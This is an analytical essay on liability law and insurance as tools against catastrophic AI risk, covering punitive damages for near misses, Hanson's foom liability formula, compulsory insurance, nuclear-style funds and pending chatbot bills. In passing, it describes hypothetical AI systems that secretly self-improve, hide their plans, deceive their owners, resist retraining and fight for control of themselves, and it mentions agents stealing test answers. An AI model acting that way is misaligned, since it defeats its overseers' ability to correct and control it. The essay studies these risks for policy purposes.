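Extinction is a hundred times less likely than the smaller disaster but accounts for almost 99% of the award, even without counting future generations. Courts, however, generally leave out what a life was worth to the person who died. Weil pointed out that under a strict reading of this rule, the damages for a quick and painless extinction would be zero, because there would be no medical bills and no bereaved relatives. Weil doubted that judges would read the rule so literally but wanted legislators to change it.

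Weil says insurance policies tend to be capped at around $10 billion, though the original paper treated harms as insurable up to $1 trillion. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, suggests that insurers could cover all or most of a $20 billion loss. A $2 billion award is below all of these limits, but $162 billion is far more than today's insurers would cover, so the company would have to find most of the money itself.

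Even a small risk can make the award too large to collect. If a near miss has a 50% chance of happening, a company that can pay $10 billion can cover the full award for an extinction risk of up to about 1 in 16 million, and one that can pay $1 trillion can cover it for a risk of up to 1 in 160,000. Weil conceded that the award would be too big if the risk were 50%, but then mentioned 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 as risks that a near miss might reveal. Even at 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is $80 trillion.

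Above these limits, the original problem returns. Suppose a trillion-dollar company could reduce the risk that its model causes human extinction from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, which would save 7.2 million lives on average. A near miss would bankrupt the company at either level of risk, so punitive damages give it no reason to pay for the improvement. They do give it a strong reason to avoid near misses, because it has a 50% chance of losing everything if it releases the model. For very dangerous systems, Weil's proposal would therefore work more like a ban than a price. That may be a good result, but companies would no longer pay in proportion to the risk, which is the main attraction of liability.

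### Whether near misses will happen

In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) accepts that punitive damages would not deter companies from taking uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce warning shots. For each dangerous system, the mechanism only requires a high probability of at least one near miss before the catastrophe. If companies expect a near miss and take enough care to prevent it, they might never pay any damages.

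In *Foom Liability*, the economist Robin Hanson gives a reason to expect near misses from "foom", a scenario in which an AI system improves itself so quickly that it escapes human control. For foom to end in extinction, the system must make a huge and secret improvement, its goals must change radically, and its owners must notice nothing until they can no longer stop it. Hanson thinks that for every case in which all of this happens, there are probably many in which something goes wrong for the AI, such as a failed attempt to hide its plans.

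This argument is more convincing for clumsy systems than for very capable ones. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, worried that an AI system would either be harmless or do terrible things and get away with them. Weil replied that a system might act too early because it expects its developers to retrain it and change its goals. Or it might care only about a narrow goal, such as finishing its clinical trial, and not mind being caught afterwards. But Weil acknowledged that some kinds of failure may have no near misses and would need other policies. Misuse could be one of them, since a terrorist might succeed in making a pathogen on the first attempt.

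A near miss must also injure someone in a way the law compensates. The Hugging Face breach resembles the failures Weil has in mind, but stolen test answers may not count as a compensable loss. If compensatory damages are zero, Weil's formula sets punitive damages at zero too, however dangerous the agents were.

Even when a near miss leads to a lawsuit, it may have little to do with the catastrophe. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects that harms correlated with uninsurable risks might be difficult to find. Weil accepts that the cheapest ways of preventing ordinary injuries might do little to prevent catastrophes, but sees no strong reason to expect this. Neither offers much evidence. In a post on the formula, Weil explains how evaluators could begin to estimate N, but offers no comparable method for the elasticities and invites safety researchers to work on the problem.

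### Suppressing and concealing near misses

Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe any less likely, which Weil told AXRP was a real worry. The multiplier gives some protection. Suppose a company that has created $1 billion in expected uninsurable harm reduces the chance of a near miss from 50% to 25% and does nothing else. The award after a near miss rises from $2 billion to $4 billion, so the company's average payment stays at $1 billion. But if the jury bases CT on actual harm, the award stays at $1 billion and the average payment falls from $500 million to $250 million.

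The company's ability to pay limits the protection. A company that can pay $10 billion begins to gain once the chance of a near miss falls below 10%, because the award is then too large to collect in full. If it eliminates near misses entirely, it pays nothing, as Weil notes. With the multiplier, jurors would also have to estimate how likely the accident was before it happened.

Weil's proposal could also strengthen the incentive that Ramakrishnan describes for companies not to investigate risks. If a developer's own tests put the risk of extinction at 1 in 100,000, plaintiffs could cite them as evidence for an award ten times as large as a 1 in a million risk would justify. Weil's definition of N reduces this incentive, because it includes what the company should have known as well as what it did know. But if nobody ran the tests, a plaintiff would have to prove what they would have found.

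### Asking a jury for the probability of catastrophe

In Weil's plan, jurors would rely on experts who have evaluated the model. For each way the model might cause a catastrophe, the experts would estimate the chance that it is capable of doing so and the chance that it would do so if it could. If those chances are 1% and 0.1%, and the result would be a million deaths, valued at $10 trillion, that possibility adds $100 million to N. The total for all the possibilities the experts examine is a lower bound, since they are bound to miss some.

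Jurors would have to judge the risk as it stood when the company trained or released the model. Weil writes in his post that evaluators should not raise their probability estimates because an accident later happened, since the company could not have known it would. On AXRP, he allowed some adjustment, because the way a system fails may reveal what its developer should have known. Jurors may find this distinction hard to apply after listening to the victims.

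Trout expects courts' estimates of the risk to be ad hoc, to vary widely and to leave out much of the available information. Experts also disagree enormously. If one witness puts the risk of extinction at 1 in a million and another puts it at 1 in 1,000, the damages they imply differ by a factor of a thousand. Weil answers that any policy on AI risk depends, at least implicitly, on an estimate of that risk, and that a jury has the advantage of knowing how the system failed. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks regulators can avoid estimating the risk altogether. But a regulator can often tell that a precaution is worth requiring without knowing whether the risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million, whereas a punitive award is proportional to the risk.

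Weil can accept inaccurate juries but not biased ones. Experimental evidence suggests that juries may be both. In *Shared outrage and erratic awards*, Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998) asked people eligible for jury service to judge personal injury cases. They largely agreed on how outrageous the defendant's behaviour was and how severely to punish it, but their dollar awards were erratic. The size of the company, which has no place in Weil's formula, also had a pronounced effect on the awards.

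Random errors in jury awards do not cancel out, either, once some awards are too large to collect. If a jury is equally likely to award $24 billion or $300 billion, the average award is the correct $162 billion. But a company that can pay at most $200 billion would pay an average of only $112 billion.

Trout also doubts that punitive damages would make companies safer, because the signal is so indirect and noisy. Companies might find good lawyers a better investment than safety. In a case worth $162 billion, persuading the jury to lower its estimate of the risk by a tenth would save the defendant $16 billion. Trout would rather have developers pay the government a risk-based fee in advance. Weil relies on early legislation and compulsory insurance to make the threat of damages clearer, but neither would stop companies from spending on lawyers.

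Some developers may not expect to pay at all. A foreign company with few assets in the country where people are injured could ignore a judgment against it, so Weil suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's awards. Governments that build or use AI would often be immune from suit, and their officials respond more to political incentives than to financial ones.

### Malice, ratios and harm to strangers

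Trout's remaining objection is that this use of punitive damages would be legally unprecedented, might violate the Constitution, and would require a major change affecting all of tort law. Weil agrees that the change is major. On AXRP, he was mildly hopeful that courts would adopt strict liability for advanced AI but thought them unlikely to change the rules on punitive damages.

Under current law, a plaintiff must show malice or recklessness to win punitive damages. The Second Restatement, which Ramakrishnan quotes, requires outrageous conduct, such as reckless indifference to the rights of others. Weil would also allow punitive damages against negligent developers and, under strict liability, even careful ones. Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning doesn't depend on malice, because a company can escape paying for harm whatever its state of mind. But many lawyers think punitive damages exist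 to express society's disapproval, and on that view it makes little sense to punish a company that did nothing wrong. State courts or legislatures could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, though Weil admitted it would be odd to do so only for AI.

The Constitution is harder to change, and its Due Process Clause limits the punitive damages that state courts can award. The U.S. Supreme Court explained those limits in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003). State Farm had refused in bad faith to settle a claim against one of its customers after a car accident. *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co v Campbell (2003)*, a book chapter on the case, recounts that the customer won $1 million in compensatory damages and $145 million in punitive damages, and that the Court overturned the punitive award. The Court declined to set a fixed limit but held that few awards above a single-digit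 ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would satisfy due process.

In Weil's clinical trial example, the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages is 200 to 1. At 9 to 1, the participants could receive at most $90 million in punitive damages, less than a twentieth of the $2 billion that Weil thinks the developer should pay. To support an award of $162 billion at that ratio, a near miss would have to cause $18 billion in compensable harm, more than today's insurance policies cover.

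An earlier decision helps Weil's argument more. In *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, a ratio of 526 to 1. An oil company had tried to cheat Alliance out of royalties with a bogus claim about property rights. The lead opinion compared the award with the millions of dollars Alliance could have lost if the scheme had worked. It also gave the example of a man who fires a gun into a crowd and, by luck, breaks only a pair of glasses. A jury could make him pay much more than the glasses were worth, which is close to Weil's reasoning about near misses.

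But only potential harm to the plaintiff counts, as the Court wrote in *State Farm* and repeated in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), a case brought by a smoker's widow. A participant in the clinical trial could argue that a catastrophe would have killed them too. If a court valued that loss at $10 million, the $20 million award would be only twice the potential harm. That would be a bold argument, though, because the oil company in *TXO* intended Alliance to lose money, whereas the participant faced a small chance of dying in a disaster that nobody intended.

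*Williams* creates a further problem because, as Colby (2008) explains, the Court held that a state may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people who are not parties to the lawsuit. Almost everyone an AI catastrophe would kill falls into that group. Jurors may consider the danger to others when they decide how reprehensible the defendant's conduct was, according to an abstract by Byron Stier on LexBlog, but each plaintiff should receive only their own share of the punitive damages. Weil's formula divides the total into shares, which prevents several plaintiffs from each charging the company for the whole risk, but the total is still based almost entirely on possible harm to people outside the lawsuit.

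Weil thinks a statute might satisfy some of the Supreme Court's concerns, because due process is partly about giving companies fair notice of what they may have to pay. Notice would help most with the malice requirement and perhaps with the ratio. It would help less with *Williams*, where the problem is whose injuries the court is punishing the company for.

### Societal damages and Hanson's checklist

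One way around *Williams* might be to stop treating the money as punishment. Colby argues that the decision leaves room for damages that exceed compensation without being punitive, including the kind that economists favour for deterrence. Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, had already proposed something similar. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' summary, *Punitive Damages as Societal Damages by Catherine M. Sharkey*, Sharkey (2003) would divide punitive damages into "anti-social penalties", which would punish the defendant, and "societal damages", which would redress the harm that the defendant did to people other than the plaintiff. In a later chapter, *Punitive Damages Transformed into Societal Damages*, Sharkey observes that courts limit punitive awards because they worry about disproportionate punishment. That worry would be much weaker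 if the money were not a punishment.

Weil's AI safety fund would fit Sharkey's approach, since the company would pay part of the damages to someone other than the plaintiff. But Sharkey's societal damages are for harm that people have suffered, such as losses to other customers whom the same insurer cheated, and nobody has suffered the catastrophe that Weil wants companies to pay for. Her approach therefore helps with the objection that the potential victims are not in court, but not with the objection that they are unharmed.

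Hanson's proposal avoids asking jurors for the probability of a catastrophe. *Foom Liability* would make AI owners strictly liable for certain harms and calculate the total damages as

D = (M + H) × Fᵏ

H is the harm to the victims, and legislators would choose M and F. The exponent k (Hanson's N) is how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm. The conditions are that the system was improving itself, acted as an agent, had a wide scope of tasks, intentionally deceived people, changed greatly in its values, fought its owners for control of itself, and stole other people's property, and that its owners monitored it negligently.

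In the earlier clinical trial example, the harm was $10 million. If legislators set M at $1 million and F at 3, the developer would owe $297 million if three conditions contributed, such as agency, deception and negligent monitoring, and about $72 billion if all eight did. Because M is greater than zero, even an incident that did almost no damage could lead to a large award. Weil's formula cannot produce a large award in such a case, so Hanson's might work better for a case like the Hugging Face breach, provided that someone had the right to sue.

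Hanson presents the idea as a compromise that would do a lot of good if the risk of foom is high and little harm if it is low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, responded that it could help if countries enforced it worldwide. Weil told AXRP that Hanson's formula seemed arbitrary. Several of the conditions are matters of degree, so jurors would still have a lot of discretion, and there is no obvious reason to weight all eight equally. Filan suggested looking for a simple rule that approximates Weil's formula. Weil thought such a rule would be very valuable and that legislators could write it into a statute, but did not think anyone yet had the technical knowledge to design it. A checklist would be easier to apply than Weil's formula but would still face the constitutional limits, since even the $297 million award has a ratio of almost 29 to 1.

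No bill appears to adopt either formula. Weil told AXRP that legislators who change liability law almost always make it harder to sue, and that many of the state legislators Weil had spoken to were afraid of opposing the technology industry. Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) describes a talk at Harvard that February in which Weil again recommended punitive damages for uninsurable risks. Ramakrishnan lists Weil's original paper, under a new title, as forthcoming in the *Oregon Law Review* in 2027. Weil wants the details ready in case legislators begin to consider banning or pausing advanced AI, since making companies pay for the risks they take would then look like the moderate option.

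## Insurance and shared funds for losses a company cannot pay

A company worth $5 billion that could cause a $50 billion loss is judgment-proof. It could pay for at most a tenth of the damage, so it has a financial reason to consider only that tenth. If the loss has a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected harm is $500 million a year, but the company can expect to pay only $50 million of it. It would therefore reject a $100 million safeguard that removed the danger completely. If the accident then happened, the victims would collect at most ten cents for every dollar lost.

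Punitive damages help only if a near miss happens before a catastrophe and the company can afford the award. Other proposals bring in money from insurers, rival companies or the state, which would then have their own reasons to watch the company creating the risk.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

A company can become unable to pay without causing a catastrophe. Character Technologies, the chatbot company that Megan Garcia sued over her son's suicide, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Chapter 11 allows a company to reorganise or sell itself under court supervision while its creditors wait. Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. When it filed, it had between $50 million and $100 million in assets, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), and more than $50 million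 in debts, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

Lawsuits were only part of the reason Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing in which the company blamed its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". The company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026 and was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month in August. Earlier that year, it had agreed to settle five families' cases, including Garcia's.

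A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most private lawsuits against a company, so an injured person with an unresolved claim has to submit it to the bankruptcy court. Lenders with collateral are paid first, followed by the costs of the bankruptcy itself. Injured people usually rank with ordinary unsecured creditors, who share whatever remains in proportion to their claims. If $15 million remained for $60 million of such claims, a family with a $4 million claim would receive $1 million.

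Little money may be left to share. The company announced two winning bids in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which is backed by an investment fund, offered more than $32 million for the platform, and Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain other assets. Only $24.7 million of the platform bid is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), so the two sales would raise at most about $45 million in cash. If the company kept losing money at August's rate, it would lose more than $20 million between the bankruptcy filing and December 31, when it expects to complete the sales.

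The company is asking the court to let it sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Claimants could then seek a share of the sale money but generally could not sue the new owner over earlier injuries. Protecting a buyer from such lawsuits may have been part of the purpose of the bankruptcy. Wired reported that Disney asked the company to file for bankruptcy so that Disney could acquire the technology without the legal problems, according to Park (2026) in *Disney Wants Character.AI's Tech Without Its Lawsuits*. A judge was due to consider both sales on December 7 and 8. Objections from 42 state attorneys general concerned the privacy of users' conversations, not compensation. The October filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed did not address what would happen to the lawsuits.

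Claimants may have other sources of money. The pause does not normally protect other defendants, and Garcia had also sued Google. If Character Technologies had a liability policy that covered the injuries, claimants could usually still collect from the insurer, but the company was not required to buy one.

### Compulsory insurance

Weil would require AI developers to carry liability insurance, with a higher minimum for more dangerous models. Evaluators would test what a model can do and estimate how much harm it could cause. The developer could release the model only after an insurer had agreed to provide that much cover. Before agreeing, the insurer would examine the model and its safeguards, set a premium and perhaps demand changes.

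Suppose the law required the $5 billion company to buy $20 billion of cover, about as much as Trout thinks insurers could provide. The cover and the company's own assets would make $25 billion available after the accident, or half of the loss instead of a tenth. The insurer would need to charge at least $200 million a year to cover its expected payments. If the company halved the risk and could prove it, the premium should fall by about $100 million a year, a much stronger incentive than the $25 million a year it would save in expected payments from its own assets.

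But the premium falls only if the insurer can tell that the risk has fallen. Otherwise, a careful company pays as much as a careless one. Insurance can even make accidents more likely, because a company has less reason to prevent those its insurer will pay for in full. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers limit it by inspecting their customers and making them pay the first part of any loss.

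Legislators would also have to decide what to do when a model needs more insurance than anyone sells. Requiring $50 billion of insurance for the model in the example would in effect ban it, but requiring only $20 billion would leave nobody to pay for half of the loss.

### What insurers are doing

Insurers have been cautious even about much smaller losses. A business's ordinary liability policy may cover an accident involving AI because nobody thought to exclude it. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that the insurers AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from some of their policies. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet.

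Insurers mainly worry that many customers could make claims at once. An insurer that covers 10,000 bakeries against fire can rely on most of them not burning down in the same year. But if the same AI model runs the accounts of all 10,000, one fault could affect every customer on the same day. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that led to thousands of losses.

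AI developers have little insurance compared with the harm they might cause. In October 2025 the newspaper reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of insurance against new AI risks, though one of the paper's sources said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million would cover only 0.6% of a $50 billion loss.

Other insurers have started covering AI. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began selling policies backed by Lloyd's of London underwriters for losses caused by AI systems that perform badly. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched the same year, audits AI agents against its own safety standard and offers insurance for those that pass. Both give AI companies and their customers a reason to test products more carefully, but the policies are meant for ordinary business failures. Customers whose insurers exclude AI accidents have a different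 reason to be careful, because they have to bear the losses themselves. But if a company can't pay for the harm it causes, an exclusion mainly leaves the victims with less money to claim.

### When insurers make companies safer

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout concludes that buying insurance can reduce harm overall, despite moral hazard, when companies would otherwise take too little care. Companies may do so because they could not pay for the damage, because competitors are pressing them to move fast, or because they underestimate the danger. Collecting premiums does not by itself prevent accidents, and whether insurers reduce harm in these cases depends on the kind of customer, risk and insurer, and on the structure of the market.

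Trout thinks insurance is most likely to help prevent catastrophic accidents that do not involve a defective product. Customers can stop buying a dangerous product, but they may not care about a danger to strangers, and managers are especially likely to misjudge a disaster they have never seen. An insurer that could lose several billion dollars also has more reason to send its own engineers. For small, frequent losses, it can often set a profitable premium from past claims without trying to change its customers' behaviour. Even when research could prevent accidents, an insurer may not pay for it if rivals can use the results and charge less.

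Trout finds that frontier AI has many of the features that would allow insurers to reduce risk, but doubts that the market will do this without government intervention. One option is to require developers to insure against catastrophes, while leaving routine losses to the ordinary market. The requirement should encourage developers to use a specialised insurer or a mutual, which its customers own together. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement with a pure captive, an insurer owned only by that developer. A captive's money ultimately comes from the developer, so nobody outside the company would have a reason to object to a dangerous release.

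The record of AI insurers so far does not support this strong a case for insurance. The case relies mainly on other industries, and an insurer can inspect a boiler with more confidence than anyone can inspect an AI model. Nuclear power is the closest precedent for insuring a rare disaster.

### The nuclear model

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combines compulsory insurance with a fund that the whole American nuclear industry supports. Since January 2024, the operator of a large reactor has had to carry $500 million of liability insurance for each site. Operators buy this insurance from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies that share the risk because none would want to bear it alone.

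If an accident causes more damage than that, every operator in the country must contribute, whoever was at fault. Operators owe up to about $166 million for each reactor, including a surcharge for legal costs, and pay it in annual instalments of no more than about $25 million. With about 95 reactors, these contributions could raise roughly $15.8 billion, bringing the total available to about $16.3 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond this cap. Congress has promised to consider what else victims need, but has not promised a particular amount.

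Operators have never had to make these contributions. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, well within the plant's insurance coverage.

Victims do not have to work out which of many companies has the money to pay them, because the operator's insurance also covers its suppliers, builders and anyone else who turns out to be liable. Many other countries go further and make the operator the only company that victims can sue. In the United States, operators must also give up many of their legal defences after a serious enough accident, so victims do not have to prove negligence.

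The common fund gives each operator only a small direct incentive to be careful. The owner of one reactor would pay about 1% of the contributions whether the accident happened at its own plant or another. It has stronger reasons to avoid an accident, such as losing the reactor or its licence. But the fund gives operators a reason to care about each other's safety. After Three Mile Island, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and rates plants. The mutual that insures the plants against damage considers those ratings when it sets premiums. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission also licenses and inspects reactors, so it is hard to tell how much of the industry's safety record is due to insurance.

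Trout proposed a similar system for AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). Developers of frontier models would have strict but limited liability for events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses, and they would have to insure against it. They would also be the only parties liable. This would help patients who could not tell whether a hospital, a software supplier or the model's developer had caused their injuries. But a hospital that knew only the developer would have to pay would have less reason to follow the developer's instructions.

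Each AI developer would have to contribute more than a reactor operator does, because far fewer companies build frontier models than operate reactors. Five developers contributing $166 million each would raise only $830 million. To cover the $45 billion that the company in the example cannot pay, each would have to contribute $9 billion, which is more than that company is worth.

### Making rivals pay the excess

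Under shared residual liability, the company that causes a disaster pays first, using any insurance it has. If that isn't enough, the other frontier developers pay the rest, perhaps in proportion to their revenue or the computing power they use. The purest form of the scheme doesn't cap what they owe.

In the running example, the company would lose its $5 billion and its rivals would owe the remaining $45 billion. Four rivals of equal size would each owe $11.25 billion. With a 1% chance of the accident each year, each rival would expect to pay $112.5 million a year for the company's accident. The four rivals' expected payments and the company's own $50 million add up to the full expected harm of $500 million a year. The rivals would therefore find it worthwhile to pay for the $100 million safeguard themselves, if they could agree to and the company let them install it.

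The careless company's own incentive would not change, however, since it could still lose only $5 billion. The scheme therefore depends on whether its rivals can influence it. They know more about AI than an insurer does, and might agree on safety standards, inspect one another's tests or publicise dangerous behaviour. But they would be reluctant to show trade secrets to competitors, and each would prefer the others to do the expensive monitoring. If the law let them exclude reckless developers, they might also use that power to shut out a competitor that charges less, so competition authorities would have good reason to worry.

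Japanese law sets no limit on a nuclear operator's liability, but Tokyo Electric Power could not pay for the damage from the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster by itself. The government created a body to finance the compensation and required the other nuclear operators to contribute. This helped the victims, but the obligation came too late to give the other operators a reason to watch Tokyo Electric before the accident. A similar obligation would give AI developers a reason to watch each other only if they knew about it in advance.

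One disaster could also bankrupt several companies. A catastrophe serious enough to exhaust one developer's assets might drive customers and investors away from the whole industry, leaving its rivals with less money just when they had to help pay for the loss. Legislators could prevent these bankruptcies by capping each company's contribution, but some of the loss would then remain unpaid.

### The state as insurer

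Only a government could pay for some disasters. Trout's 2024 paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the state cover the risks private insurers cannot. Developers would have to join the programme and pay a fee based on how dangerous their own models are. The paper objects to Weil's proposal for punitive damages. Unlike those damages, the fee would not depend on a near miss, a lawsuit or a jury.

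For a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing a million people, the fee would be $1 billion a year. A developer that halved the risk would save $500 million a year, so developers would have a continuing reason to look for ways to reduce risk.

The difficult part is estimating the risk. Trout would survey experts, including those who work for the developers, and pay them using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts how the others will answer. Experts earn a bonus if their answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted. For example, if 30% choose "1 in 10,000" but the group expected only 15% to, those who chose it earn the bonus. In theory, experts earn the most by answering honestly, because people who hold an opinion have some evidence that others share it, and people who don't tend to underestimate how common it is.

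The method can reward experts for saying what they believe, but honest experts may all be wrong about a technology that has never caused such a disaster. Many of the best-informed experts also work for the companies that would pay the fees, and a small group could agree on its answers in advance.

Trout recommends spending the fees on safety research that developers help to choose. Under the matching formula, called quadratic financing, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions:

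F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

If one developer gives a project $4 million, the public fund adds nothing, but if four developers give $1 million each, the fund adds $12 million, for a total of $16 million. The formula favours research that several companies find useful but that each would otherwise leave the others to fund.

The state could not really insure against the worst risks. Nobody could collect after human extinction, so the part of the fee that covers extinction would be a tax on danger. A 1 in a million annual risk of extinction would add $80 billion a year to the fee, more than most developers could pay, so they would have to make the model safer or keep it off the market. Even the disaster that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion at $10 million a life. That is more than the US federal government spends in a year, so its promise to pay would be only partly credible.

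Politicians might also keep the fees too low. For decades, the federal flood insurance programme charged many homeowners less than their risk justified, and it owes the Treasury more than $20 billion. AI companies could lobby for the same treatment, arguing that high fees would help foreign rivals. If they succeeded, taxpayers would bear the risk and developers would have little reason to reduce it.

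### Who bears the loss above a cap

The table divides the $50 billion loss in the running example. It assumes that the insurance schemes include $20 billion of private cover and that five developers would each contribute at most $2 billion to a nuclear-style fund. It leaves out premiums and fees.

| Arrangement | Company at fault | Insurers | Rivals | State | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | $5bn | $0 | $0 | $0 | $45bn |
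| Compulsory insurance | $5bn | $20bn | $0 | $0 | $25bn |
| Nuclear-style fund with a cap | $2bn | $20bn | $8bn | $0 | $20bn |
| Shared residual liability | $5bn | $0 | $45bn | $0 | $0 |
| State cover above private insurance | $5bn | $20bn | $0 | $25bn | $0 |

Companies like a cap because they know the most they can lose. They can borrow against a business that one accident will not destroy, and insurers can cover a liability with a known limit. Congress included a cap in the Price-Anderson Act because utilities and reactor makers were unwilling to build nuclear plants without one.

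Consumer advocates have reason to object to the same feature. Under the capped fund, the company at fault would keep $3 billion while $20 billion of its victims' losses went unpaid. The victims would still do better than under ordinary liability, but they would lose their right to that $3 billion. The cap would deprive victims of much more if the company were worth $1 trillion, since without it the company could pay for everything. With the cap, such a company would also have no financial reason to care whether an accident did $50 billion of damage or $500 billion.

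A cap can turn out to be far too low. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated that compensation for the Fukushima nuclear accident would cost 7.9 trillion yen, then about $70 billion. That is more than four times what the American nuclear fund could raise today.

The US Supreme Court upheld the cap on liability for nuclear accidents, then $560 million, in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). The Court considered the cap a fair exchange, partly because victims no longer had to prove negligence and partly because Congress had promised to act if damages exceeded it. AI developers could offer a similar exchange, accepting strict liability and compulsory insurance in return for a limit on what they owe. Consumer advocates would have more reason to accept it if the state had a firm duty to pay for losses above the limit and charged developers for that risk in advance.

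## What consumer, ethics and catastrophe advocates want from liability

A bargain that gave victims firm guarantees and capped companies' liability would need support from groups that want different things from the courts. Liability looks like a bridge measure, a policy that several constituencies support for different reasons, because consumer advocates, AI ethics advocates and people worried about catastrophe have all asked legislators for it.

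These groups have mostly asked for liability in separate bills, however. A law is a bridge measure only if it has supporters in each group and helps with the harm each group worries about. An AI ethics organisation might endorse a bill that only compensates families hurt by chatbots, but it would be doing so to help its allies.

### Redress, fair treatment and deterrence

Consumer advocates want injured people to get money from the company that injured them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, have written a model bill for state legislators. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) compares a harmful chatbot to a charger that starts a fire, and deliberately covers adults as well as children. When EPIC (2026) supported a similar bill in Illinois, it told legislators it wanted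 "accountability for tech companies and justice for people who have suffered severe harm".

AI ethics advocates often have a different kind of victim in mind, such as someone who never gets a job interview because software marked them down for their sex or race. The AI Civil Rights Act, which Senator Ed Markey introduced in 2024 with support from civil rights groups, would ban discriminatory algorithms in decisions about jobs, housing and credit. It would also require independent audits and let individuals sue. These advocates want compensation, but they also want the employer to stop using the tool. States tend to treat discrimination and chatbots separately too. In November 2026, New Jersey legislators were considering one bill on chatbot liability and four others on AI in employment, housing and insurance decisions (Brodner, 2026, *NJ lawmakers weigh new limits on AI use in business decisions*).

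People worried about catastrophe mainly want liability to change what developers do before an accident. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, published a model state bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026). Tsalidis argues that uncertain law leaves injured people without reliable remedies and developers without clear incentives to avoid causing harm. The bill's findings also mention the potential size of the harm and the contracts that developers use to shift liability onto their business customers.

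The goals of redress and deterrence can lead to different choices about who should be able to sue. A fine that goes to the state can deter a developer as well as damages can, but it does not pay a family's medical bills. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026), most state chatbot proposals would let attorneys general enforce them and seek civil penalties, while a smaller but significant number would let individuals sue.

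### The American bills

The People-First bill would make a chatbot provider liable for any injury it causes a user through the use of its chatbot, even if it took all reasonable care. It would also declare chatbots to be products, which would settle a question that still divides the courts. The liability clause does not mention a defect, so read literally, it would make the developer in the earlier medicine-dose example pay for all $10 million in injuries, however well it had designed the feature. A judge might instead read the clause together with ordinary products liability law and require a defect.

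Winters and colleagues made the liability clause more important to adults when they revised the bill. Their January 2026 version would have required providers to assess the risks to all users every month and reduce them as regulators directed. The June version requires providers to disable dangerous design features only for users they should know are under 18. An adult harmed by such a feature would have to rely on the liability clause, which did not change.

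New Jersey's A5607 follows the January version. An Assembly committee approved it on October 19, 2026, by five votes to one with one abstention, and in mid-November it was waiting for another committee. Even its supporters may not agree on how strict it is. *Assembly Committee Passes Chatbot User Protection Bill* (Pizarro, 2026) quotes Joe Danielsen, a sponsor, as saying that the bill would ensure that providers were "taking care not to cause injury", which sounds like negligence. But *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) reports that providers could be liable even if they had exercised all reasonable care. Another New Jersey bill, A5090, is closer to Danielsen's description. It would fine generative AI platforms $20,000 for each failure to prevent certain harmful conduct, but companies that had made reasonable efforts would have a defence.

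Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. They based it partly on a model products liability law from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. The bill would create a right to sue in federal court and would cover almost any software that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. A plaintiff could win by proving that the developer designed the system carelessly, gave inadequate warnings or broke an express promise about it. A developer would also be strictly liable for an unreasonably dangerous defect.

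The Act defines harm broadly to include financial loss, reputational damage and emotional distress, which negligence law usually excludes or restricts. A consumer defrauded by a carelessly designed AI sales agent would gain a legal claim.

The Future of Life Institute's bill is narrower in that it applies only to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models that could cause death, serious injury, severe psychological harm or major disruption to infrastructure if they operated without human control. A plaintiff would still have to prove a defect under existing state law. In deciding whether there was one, judges would have to consider how well the developer had tested the model, whether a person could have stopped it in time and how easily someone could remove its safeguards. The bill is broader in that, once a plaintiff had proved a defect, everyone in the supply chain whose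 conduct contributed to the harm would be jointly and severally liable.

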